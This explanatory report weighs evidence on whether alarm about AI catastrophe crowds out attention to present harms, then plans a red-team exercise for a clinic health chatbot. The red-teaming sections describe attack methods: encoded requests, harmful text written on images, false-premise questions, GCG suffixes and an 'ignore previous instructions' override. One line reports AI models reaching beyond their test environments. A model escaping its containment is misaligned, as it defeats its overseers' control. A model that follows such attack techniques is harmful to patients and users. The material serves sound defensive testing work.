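The existential headlines did make existential risk seem more real. They raised AI's perceived capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and by 0.25 in Study 3. A ten-point version of the question in Study 3 gave weaker support. The distraction claim predicts that the same headlines should have lowered the ratings for immediate harms, and these are the changes Hoes and Gilardi found, compared with the control group:

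| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses across the three studies. At the usual cutoff of 0.05, three or four would pass by chance alone, so the researchers adjusted the P values upwards.

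Six of the seven changes are increases, the opposite of what the distraction claim predicts, though only the first is clearly different from zero. The exception is a fall of 0.42 in Study 2. Its p-value of 0.051 just misses the 0.05 cutoff, but the difference between 0.051 and 0.049 is unimportant. If Hoes and Gilardi had stopped after Study 2, critics of the extinction talk could reasonably have cited this result in their favour.

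Study 3 did not replicate the fall. Its unadjusted P value of 0.45 implies a 95% interval from roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which is hard to reconcile with a true fall of 0.42 but consistent with one of 0.1. The two studies also differed in ways that might matter. Study 3 had no British participants, and each participant rated every statement, while those in Study 2 rated one statement for each kind of outcome. Chance still seems the most likely explanation, given the number of hypotheses.

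Ratings of "impact" may also be unreliable. Participants rated existential risks about the same as immediate ones, which is odd if they took the existential outcomes literally. Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024), in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, found a more natural pattern when they asked 120 AI experts and 400 US voters about 18 scenarios. Both groups thought existential outcomes were much less likely than economic or ethical harms but much more damaging, so people can evidently worry about both and tell them apart.

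The title of Hoes and Gilardi's paper is slightly stronger than its results justify. They found no consistent evidence of distraction, which doesn't rule out a small effect. But their study is the best available evidence about individual readers, and it counts against a large effect.

The experiment can't show whether talk of catastrophe crowds out present harms in newsrooms, foundations or legislatures. Participants saw five headlines once and answered straight away, while the critics are worried about months of coverage. Participants could also rate both kinds of risk 8 out of 10, whereas editors, funders and committee chairs have to divide limited front-page space, budgets and hearing days. A few people with power over those decisions could be distracted even if the average reader is not.

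A better experiment would have people read one kind of news or the other for several weeks and then divide real money between charities. The claim would gain support if people who had repeatedly read about extinction gave less to groups working on present harms. If they gave just as much, that would be strong evidence against the claim as it applies to individuals.

### Early indicators from 2023

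The first attempt to look at institutions came in late 2023, and Swoboda and colleagues rely on it in several places. Its author worked in AI governance, closer to people worried about existential risk than to their critics, and called each line of evidence weak on its own.

Part of the evidence came from Google searches. After the alarm in the spring of 2023, searches for critics such as Timnit Gebru and for organisations that study present harms mostly held steady or rose. In a statistical model, a rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk was associated with a fall of 0.3 standard deviations in searches about copyright, and with a rise of 0.3 standard deviations in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. Most of the other links were too small to distinguish from zero. The model left out other factors that could have driven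 several kinds of search at once, so it can't show much about cause.

Funding for work on present harms held up too. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023. Ford also gave the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded, $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023. That November, ten American philanthropies said they would give more than $200 million to efforts focused on present harms.

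The UK's AI summit fits the distraction claim better. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered topics related to existential risk, and one covered threats to democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers said existing international processes and national governments could best handle the wider harms. Swoboda and colleagues find this reasonable, comparing it to climate summits that concentrate on warming and leave air pollution to others. But the agenda gave the people best known for studying present harms less to discuss at the year's most prominent AI meeting.

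All of these indicators come from a period when interest in AI was growing quickly, and such growth can raise searches and grants for every AI topic even while one topic takes share from another. The grants also predate the alarm of 2026, and foundations can take a year or more to change direction. An updated test could follow the same foundations from 2023 to 2027 and count their grants for present harms and for catastrophic risk separately. The clearest support for the distraction claim would be a foundation that cut its grants on discrimination and told the recipients it was moving the money to existential risk.

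### What journalists cover

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, measured which risks journalists write about. They gathered English-language articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 by national news outlets in 27 countries. They then used the language model GPT-4o to list the negative impacts of AI in each article and sort them into categories. An article could fall into more than one category.

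Of the 16,312 articles describing a negative impact, 50.6% covered societal risks such as job losses and political deception. Another 32.9% covered legal and rights problems such as privacy violations and discrimination, and 7.24% covered existential risks. The existential share was slightly higher in right-leaning outlets (9.1%) than in left-leaning ones (6.8%). Environmental harm, which critics of the AI industry often raise, accounted for 1.86%.

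The researchers compared GPT-4o's labels with 1,060 they had assigned by hand and found that about 15% of the model's were plainly wrong. They could download only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, partly because of paywalls. Advice on building chemical or biological weapons went into a category called content safety, so the 7.24% figure understates the coverage of catastrophic scenarios. But even if every article in that category had been about such weapons, the combined share would be under 16%, so catastrophe did not dominate the news about AI's harms through most of 2024.

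American newspapers show a similar pattern. *Disappointment or hype* (Vicsek et al., 2026) analyses 208 articles from a single year of the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal, and reports that the coverage was cautious and emphasised everyday uses and current impacts over speculative futures. If anything is crowding out stories about harm, it is more likely to be good news than talk of extinction. The media-analysis firm CARMA classed 57% of AI coverage as optimistic, according to Marketing-Interactive's *Media optimism anchors global AI narrative despite gap in public trust*, though CARMA sells media analysis and so is not an ideal source for this figure.

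None of these figures shows what happens when alarm about catastrophe suddenly rises. September 2026 is a much better test because Coxon's resignation gives it a clear starting date. Researchers could count articles about deepfakes, chatbots and discrimination in the weeks before and after 8 September. A drop, particularly at the outlets that covered his warning most heavily, would be good evidence of crowding out. If the count stayed level or rose, defenders of the crowding-out claim would have to argue that it would have risen further without him.

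### Laws on chatbots, children and frontier models

The critics care most about what governments do, and in 2025 few of the AI bills that US states considered were about the most powerful models. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, sorted 210 AI bills by subject in *The State of State AI 2025 SUPPLEMENTAL* (2025). Bills on frontier and foundation models, the large general-purpose systems at the centre of the extinction debate, made up 2.9%, compared with 3.8% for chatbots, 9.6% for employment, and 11.7% for automated decisions and other high-risk uses.

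Chatbot legislation then grew quickly. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states. Only California and New York enacted laws on companion chatbots in 2025, but fourteen states passed such laws or similar ones in 2026, as Tech Policy Press reports in *Where state AI legislation stands half way into 2026* (2026). Democrats controlled six of the fourteen states and Republicans eight.

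These laws deal with the sort of ordinary failure that critics say politicians neglect. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares twelve of them, using a somewhat narrower definition. All twelve require companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI, to detect signs of suicidal thinking, and to refer those users to help. Ten add protections for children. Under Oregon's law, when someone keeps expressing suicidal thoughts, a company must do more than repeat a helpline number, and must use clinical expertise to decide what else to do. At least eight other state laws cover mental-health chatbots.

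At least four states have regulated frontier models, compared with at least twelve that have companion-chatbot laws. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) describes a single Connecticut law with rules for frontier developers, chatbots and young people's safety, so legislators there dealt with both kinds of risk at once.

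Congress has passed very little on either catastrophic AI risks or present harms. FKKS's *Everything You Need to Know About U.S. AI Legislation and Regulation* names the notable exception as the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which bans publishing intimate images of people, including deepfakes, without their consent. Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026) reports that the GUARD Act, a bill on chatbots and age verification, advanced unanimously from the Senate Judiciary Committee in spring 2026.

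Counting laws gives a weak law the same weight as a strict one. Requiring companies to tell users that they are talking to a chatbot costs those companies little. Broad rules on discrimination or high-risk uses would cost them more, and such rules have had much less success becoming law. Engine reports that Virginia's high-risk AI bill was vetoed in 2025, and that New York's bill on algorithmic discrimination passed the state senate and went to the assembly in June 2026.

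Connecticut is the most interesting case for the distraction claim. Its legislators gave up on a broad law covering both developers and users of AI, and passed a narrower one that included frontier rules. This looks a bit like crowding out, but the broad version had already failed in earlier sessions, so the frontier rules may well have filled an existing gap. Interviews with the legislators could settle this better than any national count. The claim would be much stronger if they said that worry about catastrophe had taken time or votes away from the broad law.

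Other factors may also hold back rules on present harms. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) argues that the stories people tell about AI constrain what governments do. One of these stories is that AI is a leap forward which regulation would only hold back, and it works against rules on discrimination as well as rules on frontier models. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that President Trump had warned states not to regulate AI at all, but that by June 2026 they were increasingly doing so anyway. One of Newsom's reasons for vetoing the catastrophic-risk bill was the burden on California's AI companies, and that objection can defeat a bill on bias just as easily.

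The 2027 state legislative sessions will be the first full ones since the September alarm. If states that take up catastrophic risk then pass fewer laws on chatbots, deepfakes and employment than similar states that don't, that will be the first solid legislative evidence for the distraction claim. If the same states lead on both, as California does now, the claim will look even weaker. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the state's governor had already signed new bills on chatbots and independent audits, and that a bill to stop employers from firing people solely on an automated system's decision was awaiting his signature.

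### The White House accord and the midterms

Federal policy in September 2026 fits the distraction claim better than state law does. On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The name is confusing because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (2026).

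*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes an accord under which companies should monitor their frontier models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor to check it again, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this. The article lists the risks as cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into systems in unintended ways, but does not include bias, false information or bad advice to people in crisis.

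Two of the four effects in Swoboda and colleagues' first premise are easy to see here. Executives sat at the president's table, and the result was self-regulation aimed at the most powerful models. It is less clear that talk of extinction caused this. Basu describes the accord as a response to an alarming run of safety failures, and by then Meta had joined OpenAI and Anthropic in disclosing that its models had reached beyond their test environments. Those break-ins would probably have worried the White House even if nobody had mentioned extinction.

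It is also hard to name anything the accord displaced. Trump has resisted new AI safety rules, so the alternative was probably no federal agreement, rather than one about discrimination. The accord also does little to bind companies on catastrophic risks, since it creates no legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", and Amodei, who signed it, told reporters it was only "a start". If the accord distracts from anything, it may be from enforceable rules on both present and catastrophic harms.

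The claim that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms currently lacks a clear example. It would have one if the White House or Congress used the accord, a document about frontier risks, as a reason to override state laws on chatbots and children, because that would directly weaken protection against ordinary failures. Federal rules on frontier models that left those state laws in place would be evidence against the claim.

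The November 2026 midterm elections are another chance to test the claim, because a thirty-second advert can cover only about one concern. Researchers could check whether candidates who raised the loss of human control over AI in their adverts and speeches said less about jobs, fraud or children than similar candidates who didn't. The comparison would have to account for party and district, because a candidate in a town fighting a data centre has reasons to talk about electricity bills that are unrelated to extinction.

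### Crowding out inside safety testing

Attention could also shift among the people who test AI systems, and neither news counts nor laws would reveal it. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) introduces the term "trajectory neglect" for one version of this. The term means underestimating harms that build up over a long history of use because safety work concentrates on vivid catastrophes, single answers or identifiable incidents. Someone might rely on a companion chatbot a little more each week for a year and gradually stop seeing friends, without ever getting a reply that a tester would mark as unacceptable.

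The paper mainly warns against inferring that a system is safe for long-term use because every sampled answer was acceptable. Even a long test conversation doesn't help much if the evaluator grades only the final reply. The paper does not rank these slow harms above existential threats or call them equally severe. It also grants that a change in a user is not automatically a harm, since some studies of AI companions report brief reductions in loneliness.

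Talk of catastrophe is probably not the main reason developers neglect present harms. A company that had never heard of existential risk could still test its chatbot one answer at a time, because that is quicker and cheaper. To support the distraction claim, someone would have to find a developer whose testers dropped long-term studies of users to make room for work on bioweapons or loss of control. Outside auditors with access to a company's testing budgets could look for this.

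## Planning a red-team exercise for ordinary failures

Suppose a chain of clinics in California wants to put a health-advice chatbot on its website. Patients will describe symptoms and ask about medicines or whether they need a doctor, in English, Spanish or Khmer, the main language of Cambodia. The clinics rent a language model from a large AI company and have added their own instructions, a library of medical leaflets and a filter that blocks some topics. The launch is eight weeks away, and someone has to plan a red-team exercise.

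Earlier red-team exercises are a poor template. Feffer and colleagues reviewed six of them in 2024 and found that some organisations ran a single round of tests, while others used each round to choose what to test next. Most were looking for something as broad as "harmful" behaviour. The review lists questions to settle before, during and after an exercise. Before it starts, planners should write down which version of the system they are testing, which weakness they are looking for, why they are testing for it first and how much risk they would accept.

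The last of these is the hardest for the clinics. If one conversation in 10,000 about a sick baby ends in dangerous advice, the chatbot may still be safer than what the parents would have used instead. But someone should set the limit before the results arrive, because afterwards it is tempting to set it just above the rate the testers found.

### The product and its users

Microsoft's AI red team had tested more than 100 generative AI products by October 2024. Bullwinkel and colleagues draw eight lessons from this work, and the first is to understand what a system can do and where people will use it. The same language model might help someone write a novel in one product and summarise patient records in another, where a mistake could be far more harmful. The model's abilities also affect which attacks are worth trying. Large models can often read base64, a way of encoding text as a string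 of characters, so attackers can hide requests in it. A small model may not be able to read it, in which case testing encoded attacks would waste time.

The clinics could test the bare language model or the finished chatbot. Tests of the bare model can start before the rest of the chatbot exists, and a flaw in the model may affect every product built on it. Testing the bare model makes sense for the AI company, which can retrain it. The clinics can't, and their patients will use only the finished chatbot. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that attacks that work on a model alone may not work on the finished product, and that testers who ignore the ordinary software around the model will miss weaknesses. In one of their operations, the weak point was an outdated video-processing component, which an attacker could exploit with a malicious file to reach internal systems.

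The clinics' equivalent might be a leaflet with an old dosage table. The clinics should test the finished chatbot on a phone, as patients will use it. When it fails, they can put the same question to the model alone to see whether the problem comes from the model or from something they added.

Each language needs its own tests. Microsoft tested its Phi-3.5 models in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch, and found that safety behaviour carried over surprisingly well even though the safety training was only in English. That is encouraging for the Spanish version, but models have much less Khmer text to learn from. In the *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), run by IMDA, a Singapore government agency, more than 80 people from 14 Asian countries tried to extract protected data from simulated apps. A participant working in English needed 1.09 hours and 58 techniques to extract it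 from one app. In Khmer, the same app revealed the data immediately when asked, "Do you know any special words?" This is a good reason to test medical advice in Khmer too, although a single data leak doesn't show that the advice is worse.

Translating the English prompts isn't enough. The University of Tokyo's *Event Report* (2024), on the first Singapore challenge, describes existing red teaming as mostly focused on the West. Some Cambodians describe dizziness and palpitations as an attack of *khyâl*, or wind, and a tester working from translated prompts would probably never try the word.

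The planners must also decide whether their testers should behave like attackers or like patients. Attackers are easier to imitate because their goals are clear, and they have a reason to target the clinics if the chatbot can see patient records. Testers should start with simple tricks, since Bullwinkel and colleagues found that these often work as well as attacks that exploit a model's internal mathematics. One image-reading model usually refused harmful requests that testers typed, but often complied when they wrote the same requests on a picture. If patients can upload photos to the chatbot, testers should try writing harmful requests on them.

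For medical advice, though, ordinary users matter more. Someone who tricks the chatbot into recommending a lethal dose knows the answer came from a trick, but a worried parent who gets the same answer to a sincere question may act on it. Bullwinkel and colleagues likewise think a harmful answer is probably worse when the user didn't try to get it. But testers have less practice looking for such answers. For *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues interviewed 26 people involved in red teaming, one of whom said, "Nobody knows how to red-team for normal users."

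### Which harms to look for

Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting from a harm and working backwards to its possible causes. For the clinics, one harm would be a parent keeping a six-week-old baby with a fever at home over the weekend, when a baby that young needs urgent medical care. The chatbot might cause this by missing the age, mistranslating the temperature, agreeing with a parent who has already decided to wait, or retrieving a leaflet about older children. Each possibility suggests a different test, and a team that started from a list of known attacks might not think of any of them.

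People planning a red-team exercise tend to list the same few harms. *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a way to widen the list. The researchers asked 45 people to write down the possible benefits and harms of AI health tools. One group started right away, another first read short AI-written stories in which a tool helped or hurt someone, and a third discussed such stories with experts simulated by a language model. The researchers then sorted the harms into 17 types.

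In the group without stories, 79.1% of the harms fell into just three types: worse health or well-being, loss of a service or benefit, and violations of privacy. The researchers measured how widely each group's answers were spread using Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of a group's answers that fall into type i. H is zero when all answers are the same type, and it rises as they spread out. It was 2.329 without stories, 2.927 with stories and 3.701 with stories and discussion. Raising 2 to the power of H gives the number of equally common types that would have the same spread, which is about 5, 8 and 13 for the three groups, out of a possible 17. Some types, such as cultural harms and violence made easier by technology, came up only in the discussion group.

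A list with more types of harm isn't necessarily better. The study didn't test whether the extra harms were likely, most participants had technical backgrounds, and the two people who sorted the answers agreed only moderately. Readers may also have taken some of the harms they named from the stories. But the method is cheap enough for the clinics to try with a nurse, an interpreter and a few patients. One of them might tell a story about a woman who asks about contraception on a shared phone, and whose violent husband reads the conversation. She would need a way to hide or delete the chat, and nobody would discover that by checking medical answers.

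Organisations can also narrow the list before testing begins. For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who do red teaming or work closely with it. One wrote prompts to see whether a government chatbot repeated any of four to five thousand sensitive words, from a list compiled by government agencies and by firms that monitor public opinion. A list like this is quick to use and gives a regulator something definite to check. It would miss the advice to "wait until Monday" in the case of the baby with a fever, because that advice contains none of the listed words.

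The interviewees rarely used research on real users, and when Ren and colleagues asked whom they were trying to protect, their answers were vague. Schwartz and colleagues point to a better way to start, in a workbook from the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute. Its first step is to identify the groups an AI system is most likely to harm. The clinics already know who misses appointments, who needs an interpreter and which questions people ask on the phone, which gives them a head start on this step.

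Next, the planners have to define what counts as a failure. Of the 104 research papers in Feffer and colleagues' 2024 review, 69 covered risks whose definition people may dispute, such as hate speech, and only 19 covered risks that nearly everyone would call unacceptable, such as leaking private information. The clinics could start with failures that need no debate, such as revealing another patient's record or telling the parents of the feverish baby to wait.

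Conversations with people in distress are harder to judge. Microsoft's team has posed as users who had lost a loved one and users who said they intended to harm themselves. It is developing guidelines for such tests with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine. The guidelines describe the situation, give examples of acceptable and risky replies, and list possible harms to the user by severity.

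Bias may not show up in any single conversation. To test an image generator for gender bias, Microsoft's team wrote prompts about people such as "a secretary" and "a boss" without giving their sex, ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. The clinics could describe the same chest pain 50 times as a man's and 50 times as a woman's, and compare how often the chatbot recommends emergency care for each.

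### Who does the testing

Many of the answers need a medical expert to judge them. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a language model works well as an evaluator for simple tasks, such as spotting hate speech, but is less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine. A pharmacist will notice a dangerous drug combination that other testers would miss.

Experts are less good at imitating patients. A doctor might type "acute dyspnoea", where a patient would write "cant breathe right since lunch". Ren and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot whose developers had psychologists advise on its training. The psychologists' standard questionnaires were sound, but many users found them confusing or unsatisfying coming from an AI and lost patience with the long ones, so the developers shortened them.

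The clinics' employees know the system best and can start immediately. But *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) points out that employees may be unable to refuse the work or speak publicly about what they find. Knowing the system can also be a handicap. One of Ren and colleagues' interviewees said that red teamers who know how a model was trained tend to look for faults along the same lines, which makes them less creative.

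Members of the public are more likely to write the way patients do. The largest early experiment with public red teaming took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* reports that 2,244 people tested language models from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI. They had more than 17,000 conversations on 21 topics in two and a half days, according to OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024).

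The contestants mostly failed to make the chatbots break their own rules, but easily made them say false things. ITPro Today reports that judges accepted 76% of the submitted attempts to produce bad maths, 61% of those to produce false geography and 45% of those to produce false legal information. They accepted only 20% of the attempts to make a chatbot excuse human rights violations. The well-known trick of telling a chatbot to ignore its previous instructions failed all 580 times.

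Asking a question with a false assumption in it worked much better. One contestant asked how Qatar's position as the world's biggest iron producer affected the world economy, and the chatbot accepted the claim and praised the country's "high-quality iron ore". Qatar is not a significant iron producer. Patients often ask questions like this in good faith, such as how many antibiotics to take for flu. The clinics should ask their nurses which false beliefs they hear from patients and build questions around them.

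The DEF CON percentages don't show how often chatbots fail. Contestants submitted 2,702 attempts from more than 17,000 conversations, presumably the ones they thought had worked. Also, some companies supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied complete systems with extra safety layers. The data did not label which company's model produced which answer, so the percentages are averages across this mixture and don't describe any product people use.

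A deeper limitation of public exercises is that they usually come too late. Singh and colleagues observe that they let the public evaluate systems companies have already built, rather than shape those still in development. The clinics could avoid this by inviting patients to try a rough version while there is still time to change it. The clinics should also pay these patients. Gillespie and colleagues worry that asking marginalised people to explain their own marginalisation for a company's tests can easily become transactional.

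Automated attackers can try far more prompts than people can. Microsoft's free tool PyRIT rewrites prompts, runs known attacks and scores the answers. It can also repeat a question many times, which matters because a chatbot may give a different answer each time. Ren and colleagues report the views of 15 red teamers on such tools. Eleven had high hopes for the tools but didn't rely on them, with complaints that they were inaccurate or didn't fit the work. One interviewee, who was short of convincing misinformation to test with, found a good compromise by having ChatGPT rewrite each example he had into many versions.

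The clinics could divide the work similarly. Patients and nurses would come up with the situations, software would vary the baby's age, the spelling and the language, and medical staff who speak the language would judge the answers that matter most.

### Writing the instructions

The wording of testers' instructions affects what they find. At DEF CON, the organisers set out the tasks on a game board that, according to KQED, offered 20 points for a false claim about a historical political figure and 50 for bias against a group of people. A contestant who noticed another kind of harm had little reason to pursue it. The organisers of a later DEF CON contest tried to correct this. According to CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, they asked for flaws missing from the model card, a document that describes what a model is supposed to do.

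*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful study so far of how much the wording of the instructions matters. Feffer, Qian and colleagues first reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated. The instructions differed in thirteen ways, including their length, the examples they gave, whether they defined harm and how much time they allowed. Some were one sentence long, while others ran to more than 500 words.

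They then ran a fully automated experiment. A model rewrote the instructions from five real exercises for three kinds of harm (to a person's autonomy, body or mind), each at three levels of precision, which gave 45 sets of instructions. For physical harm, the broadest version named only "physical harm", the middle one named loss of life, and the most precise one asked for step-by-step instructions for making the poison ricin. A single attacking model wrote 100 attacks for each set and tried them on five target models. Of the 22,500 attempts, 20,812 produced usable results. Another model scored each answer from 1 to 10 and counted 6 or more as a success.

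| Harm named in the instructions | Broad | Middle | Precise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |
| All three | 18.3% | 16.1% | 17.3% |

In the bottom row, success is lowest between broad and precise instructions, but the recovery at the precise end comes entirely from psychological harm. For the other two kinds of harm, more precise instructions succeeded less often, so the row doesn't justify choosing precise instructions for every kind. Feffer and colleagues suggest that a precise request for something like ricin triggers a model's strongest defences, while a broad one can avoid them. On GLM-5.2, the most heavily guarded of the five targets they discuss, the success rate for physical harm fell from 13.9% with broad instructions to 5.3% with precise ones.

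Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples of harmful behaviour (21.7%, compared with 14.4% without) and less often when they defined harm (15.1%, compared with 18.7% without). The researchers think an example gives the attacker a pattern to copy, while a definition may trigger a refusal. Attacks with short or long instructions also succeeded more often than those with medium-length ones.

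The evidence on precision is stronger than the evidence on examples and definitions. The researchers assigned the level of precision themselves, but whether a set had examples or definitions depended on which of the five original exercises it came from. With only five originals, some other difference between them could easily explain the gap. A single model judged every answer, and no human testers took part. The main patterns held when the researchers repeated the experiment with a stronger model as the attacker, and again with a stronger model as the target.

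The instructions had a modest effect on the results. Changing the kind of harm they named shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, nearly as much as changing the target model (about 1.31). But precision, length, examples and definitions together explained only about 6% of the variation in the results.

The study's most useful lesson is about which harms an exercise covers. Feffer and colleagues argue that an exercise "cannot certify the absence of harms it never prescribed". If the clinics tell their testers to look for dangerous drug advice and they find none, this is some evidence about drug advice but almost none about other harms, such as the husband reading the chat. The experiment measured success rates rather than the range of harms found, so this lesson rests mostly on reasoning, though the reasoning is sound. A high success rate can also be misleading, because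 testers who copy one example a hundred times may succeed often but learn only one thing.

The clinics could therefore write two sets of instructions. Half of the testers would get broad instructions to use the chatbot as they or their families would and report anything that could hurt someone. The other half would get specific situations, such as "Your six-week-old son has a temperature of 38.5°C. It is Saturday night, you have no car, and you would like to hear that this can wait." The definitions of harm can go to the people judging the answers, who need them more than the testers do.

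### How much time to allow

In the six exercises from the 2024 review, crowdworkers and members of the public spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while two companies kept testing for six or seven months before release. Short sessions are cheap and let many people take part. But Feffer and colleagues found that some testers with limited time kept returning to whichever harm was easiest to produce, so harder ones may have gone untested. They noted that none of the six exercises had combined a crowd of testers, open-ended instructions, plenty of time and expert assessment of the findings. The clinics could do this on a small scale by letting twenty patients use the chatbot at home for two weeks. This would also allow long conversations, in which the chatbot might gradually start agreeing with a patient's views.

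The start date matters as much as the length. Eleven of the people Ren and colleagues interviewed described red teaming that began only after the software was finished, and four described it starting just before release. By then, fixing a serious problem may mean rebuilding something and missing the launch. One interviewee said that by the fifth day of testing, his boss was already hinting that the red team should let the defenders win. Another team got into a weather-prediction system and paused its sensors. Managers at first thought the team's made-up disaster reports might work as social media promotion, but once they understood the weakness, they were furious and ordered the attacks to stop.

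These accounts come from a few people in one country, and their managers might tell the stories differently. But the incentive they describe exists in any project with a launch date. The clinics can weaken it by testing a prototype in the first week, when changes are still easy to make. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend repeated rounds of testing and repair, which Microsoft used for its Phi-3 models, and warn that a repair can introduce new risks. Eight weeks is enough for perhaps three rounds.

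The schedule should also account for the testers' well-being. Ren and colleagues found that most companies offered red teamers no formal psychological support, even when the work involved violent or pornographic material. But the developers of the therapy chatbot arranged for a counsellor to follow up when a tester showed signs of distress. The clinics should do the same for anyone who has to pretend to be suicidal as part of a test, and should let testers decline such work.

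### Who receives the findings and who must act

At Microsoft, the red team only finds the risks, and the product teams have the resources to fix them. This way, testers don't have to defend their own design. However, it works only if the product team listens, and testers often have little power. In one government project that Ren and colleagues describe, six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers. Another red team had four part-time interns. In several organisations, the same people attacked the system and proposed the repairs. That is cheaper and probably faster, but people can be reluctant to find problems they will have to solve.

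All six exercises in the 2024 review found harmful behaviour, and none led the company to withhold the model. Releasing the models may have been right if the companies had fixed the worst problems, but they gave few details of the repairs, so outsiders often couldn't tell. Feffer and colleagues suspect that conflicting interests may keep internal teams from ever recommending that a release be blocked, and that external teams may be more willing to recommend it but often lack the power to enforce it. An engineer at an online shopping company told Ren and colleagues that her firm aimed to be the second-least compliant on AI safety, since regulators would go after the worst offender and being the safest would make the product less pleasant to use.

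The clinics should give one person the authority to delay the launch. Their medical director is a better choice than the manager responsible for the chatbot, because the manager's bonus may depend on the launch date. They should also agree in advance on what would trigger a delay. For example, if the chatbot tells the parents of the feverish baby to wait, the clinics might not launch it in that language until someone has fixed the fault and the testers have repeated the test. This rule could leave Khmer speakers without a service that everyone else has, and some of them would turn to a general chatbot that nobody has tested for them. The director might reduce this harm by offering a telephone line with an interpreter in the meantime.

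Each report should give enough detail for someone to act on the finding, including the full conversation, the language, the version of the chatbot, how many times the tester repeated the question and how often the chatbot failed. The person who fixes the fault should then try new wordings as well as the original, since a filter that blocks one sentence about a feverish baby may miss a reworded version. They should also ask some harmless questions, to check that the chatbot hasn't started sending parents to the emergency department when their child only has a cold.

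Outsiders need some detail too, though less. Only three of the six exercises published specific examples of the harmful behaviour they had found, and none gave its full cost, which makes it hard for a smaller organisation to budget for a similar one. Feffer and colleagues (2026) add that a published success rate should come with the instructions behind it, or at least a description of them if the full text could help attackers. The clinics could publish nearly everything except the ways to reach patient records. They should also list the harms they didn't test for, so that another clinic doesn't assume those harms were tested for and not found.

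Even a well-planned exercise won't give the clinics an estimate of how many patients will get bad advice. Schwartz and colleagues would use red teaming to identify failures. They would measure how common those failures are with field testing, in which people use the system normally. The clinics could start with a few hundred volunteers and have a nurse read every conversation the same day.

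## Scoring the answers and estimating how often a failure occurs

When the clinics' testers finish, they will have several hundred transcripts, and the medical director will probably want a single number. An evaluator first has to decide which answers are harmful and count them. Someone then has to work out what the count implies about patients who weren't in the test.

### Deciding which answers are harmful

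Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 23 (30.3%) did not define harm and only five developed their own definition. Most of the others borrowed a definition from earlier work or let their evaluator decide what counted as harmful.

To find out how much the evaluator matters, Wan and colleagues ran eight evaluators from these papers on the same answers. They used 520 harmful requests from AdvBench to attack two of Meta's models, Llama-2 and Llama-3, with GCG, a method that adds machine-generated text to the end of each request. One of the researchers labelled all 1,040 answers by hand and judged 48 harmful.

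| Evaluator | Success rate, Llama-2 | Success rate, Llama-3 | Harmful answers missed (of 48) | Harmless answers flagged (of 992) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% | – | – |
| List of refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 classifier | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation classifier | 3.5% | 7.7% | 35 | 45 |
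| GPT-4o, scale, no criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 16 | 16 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, no criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% | 10 | 12 |
| GPT-4o, scale, with criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | 7 | 24 |
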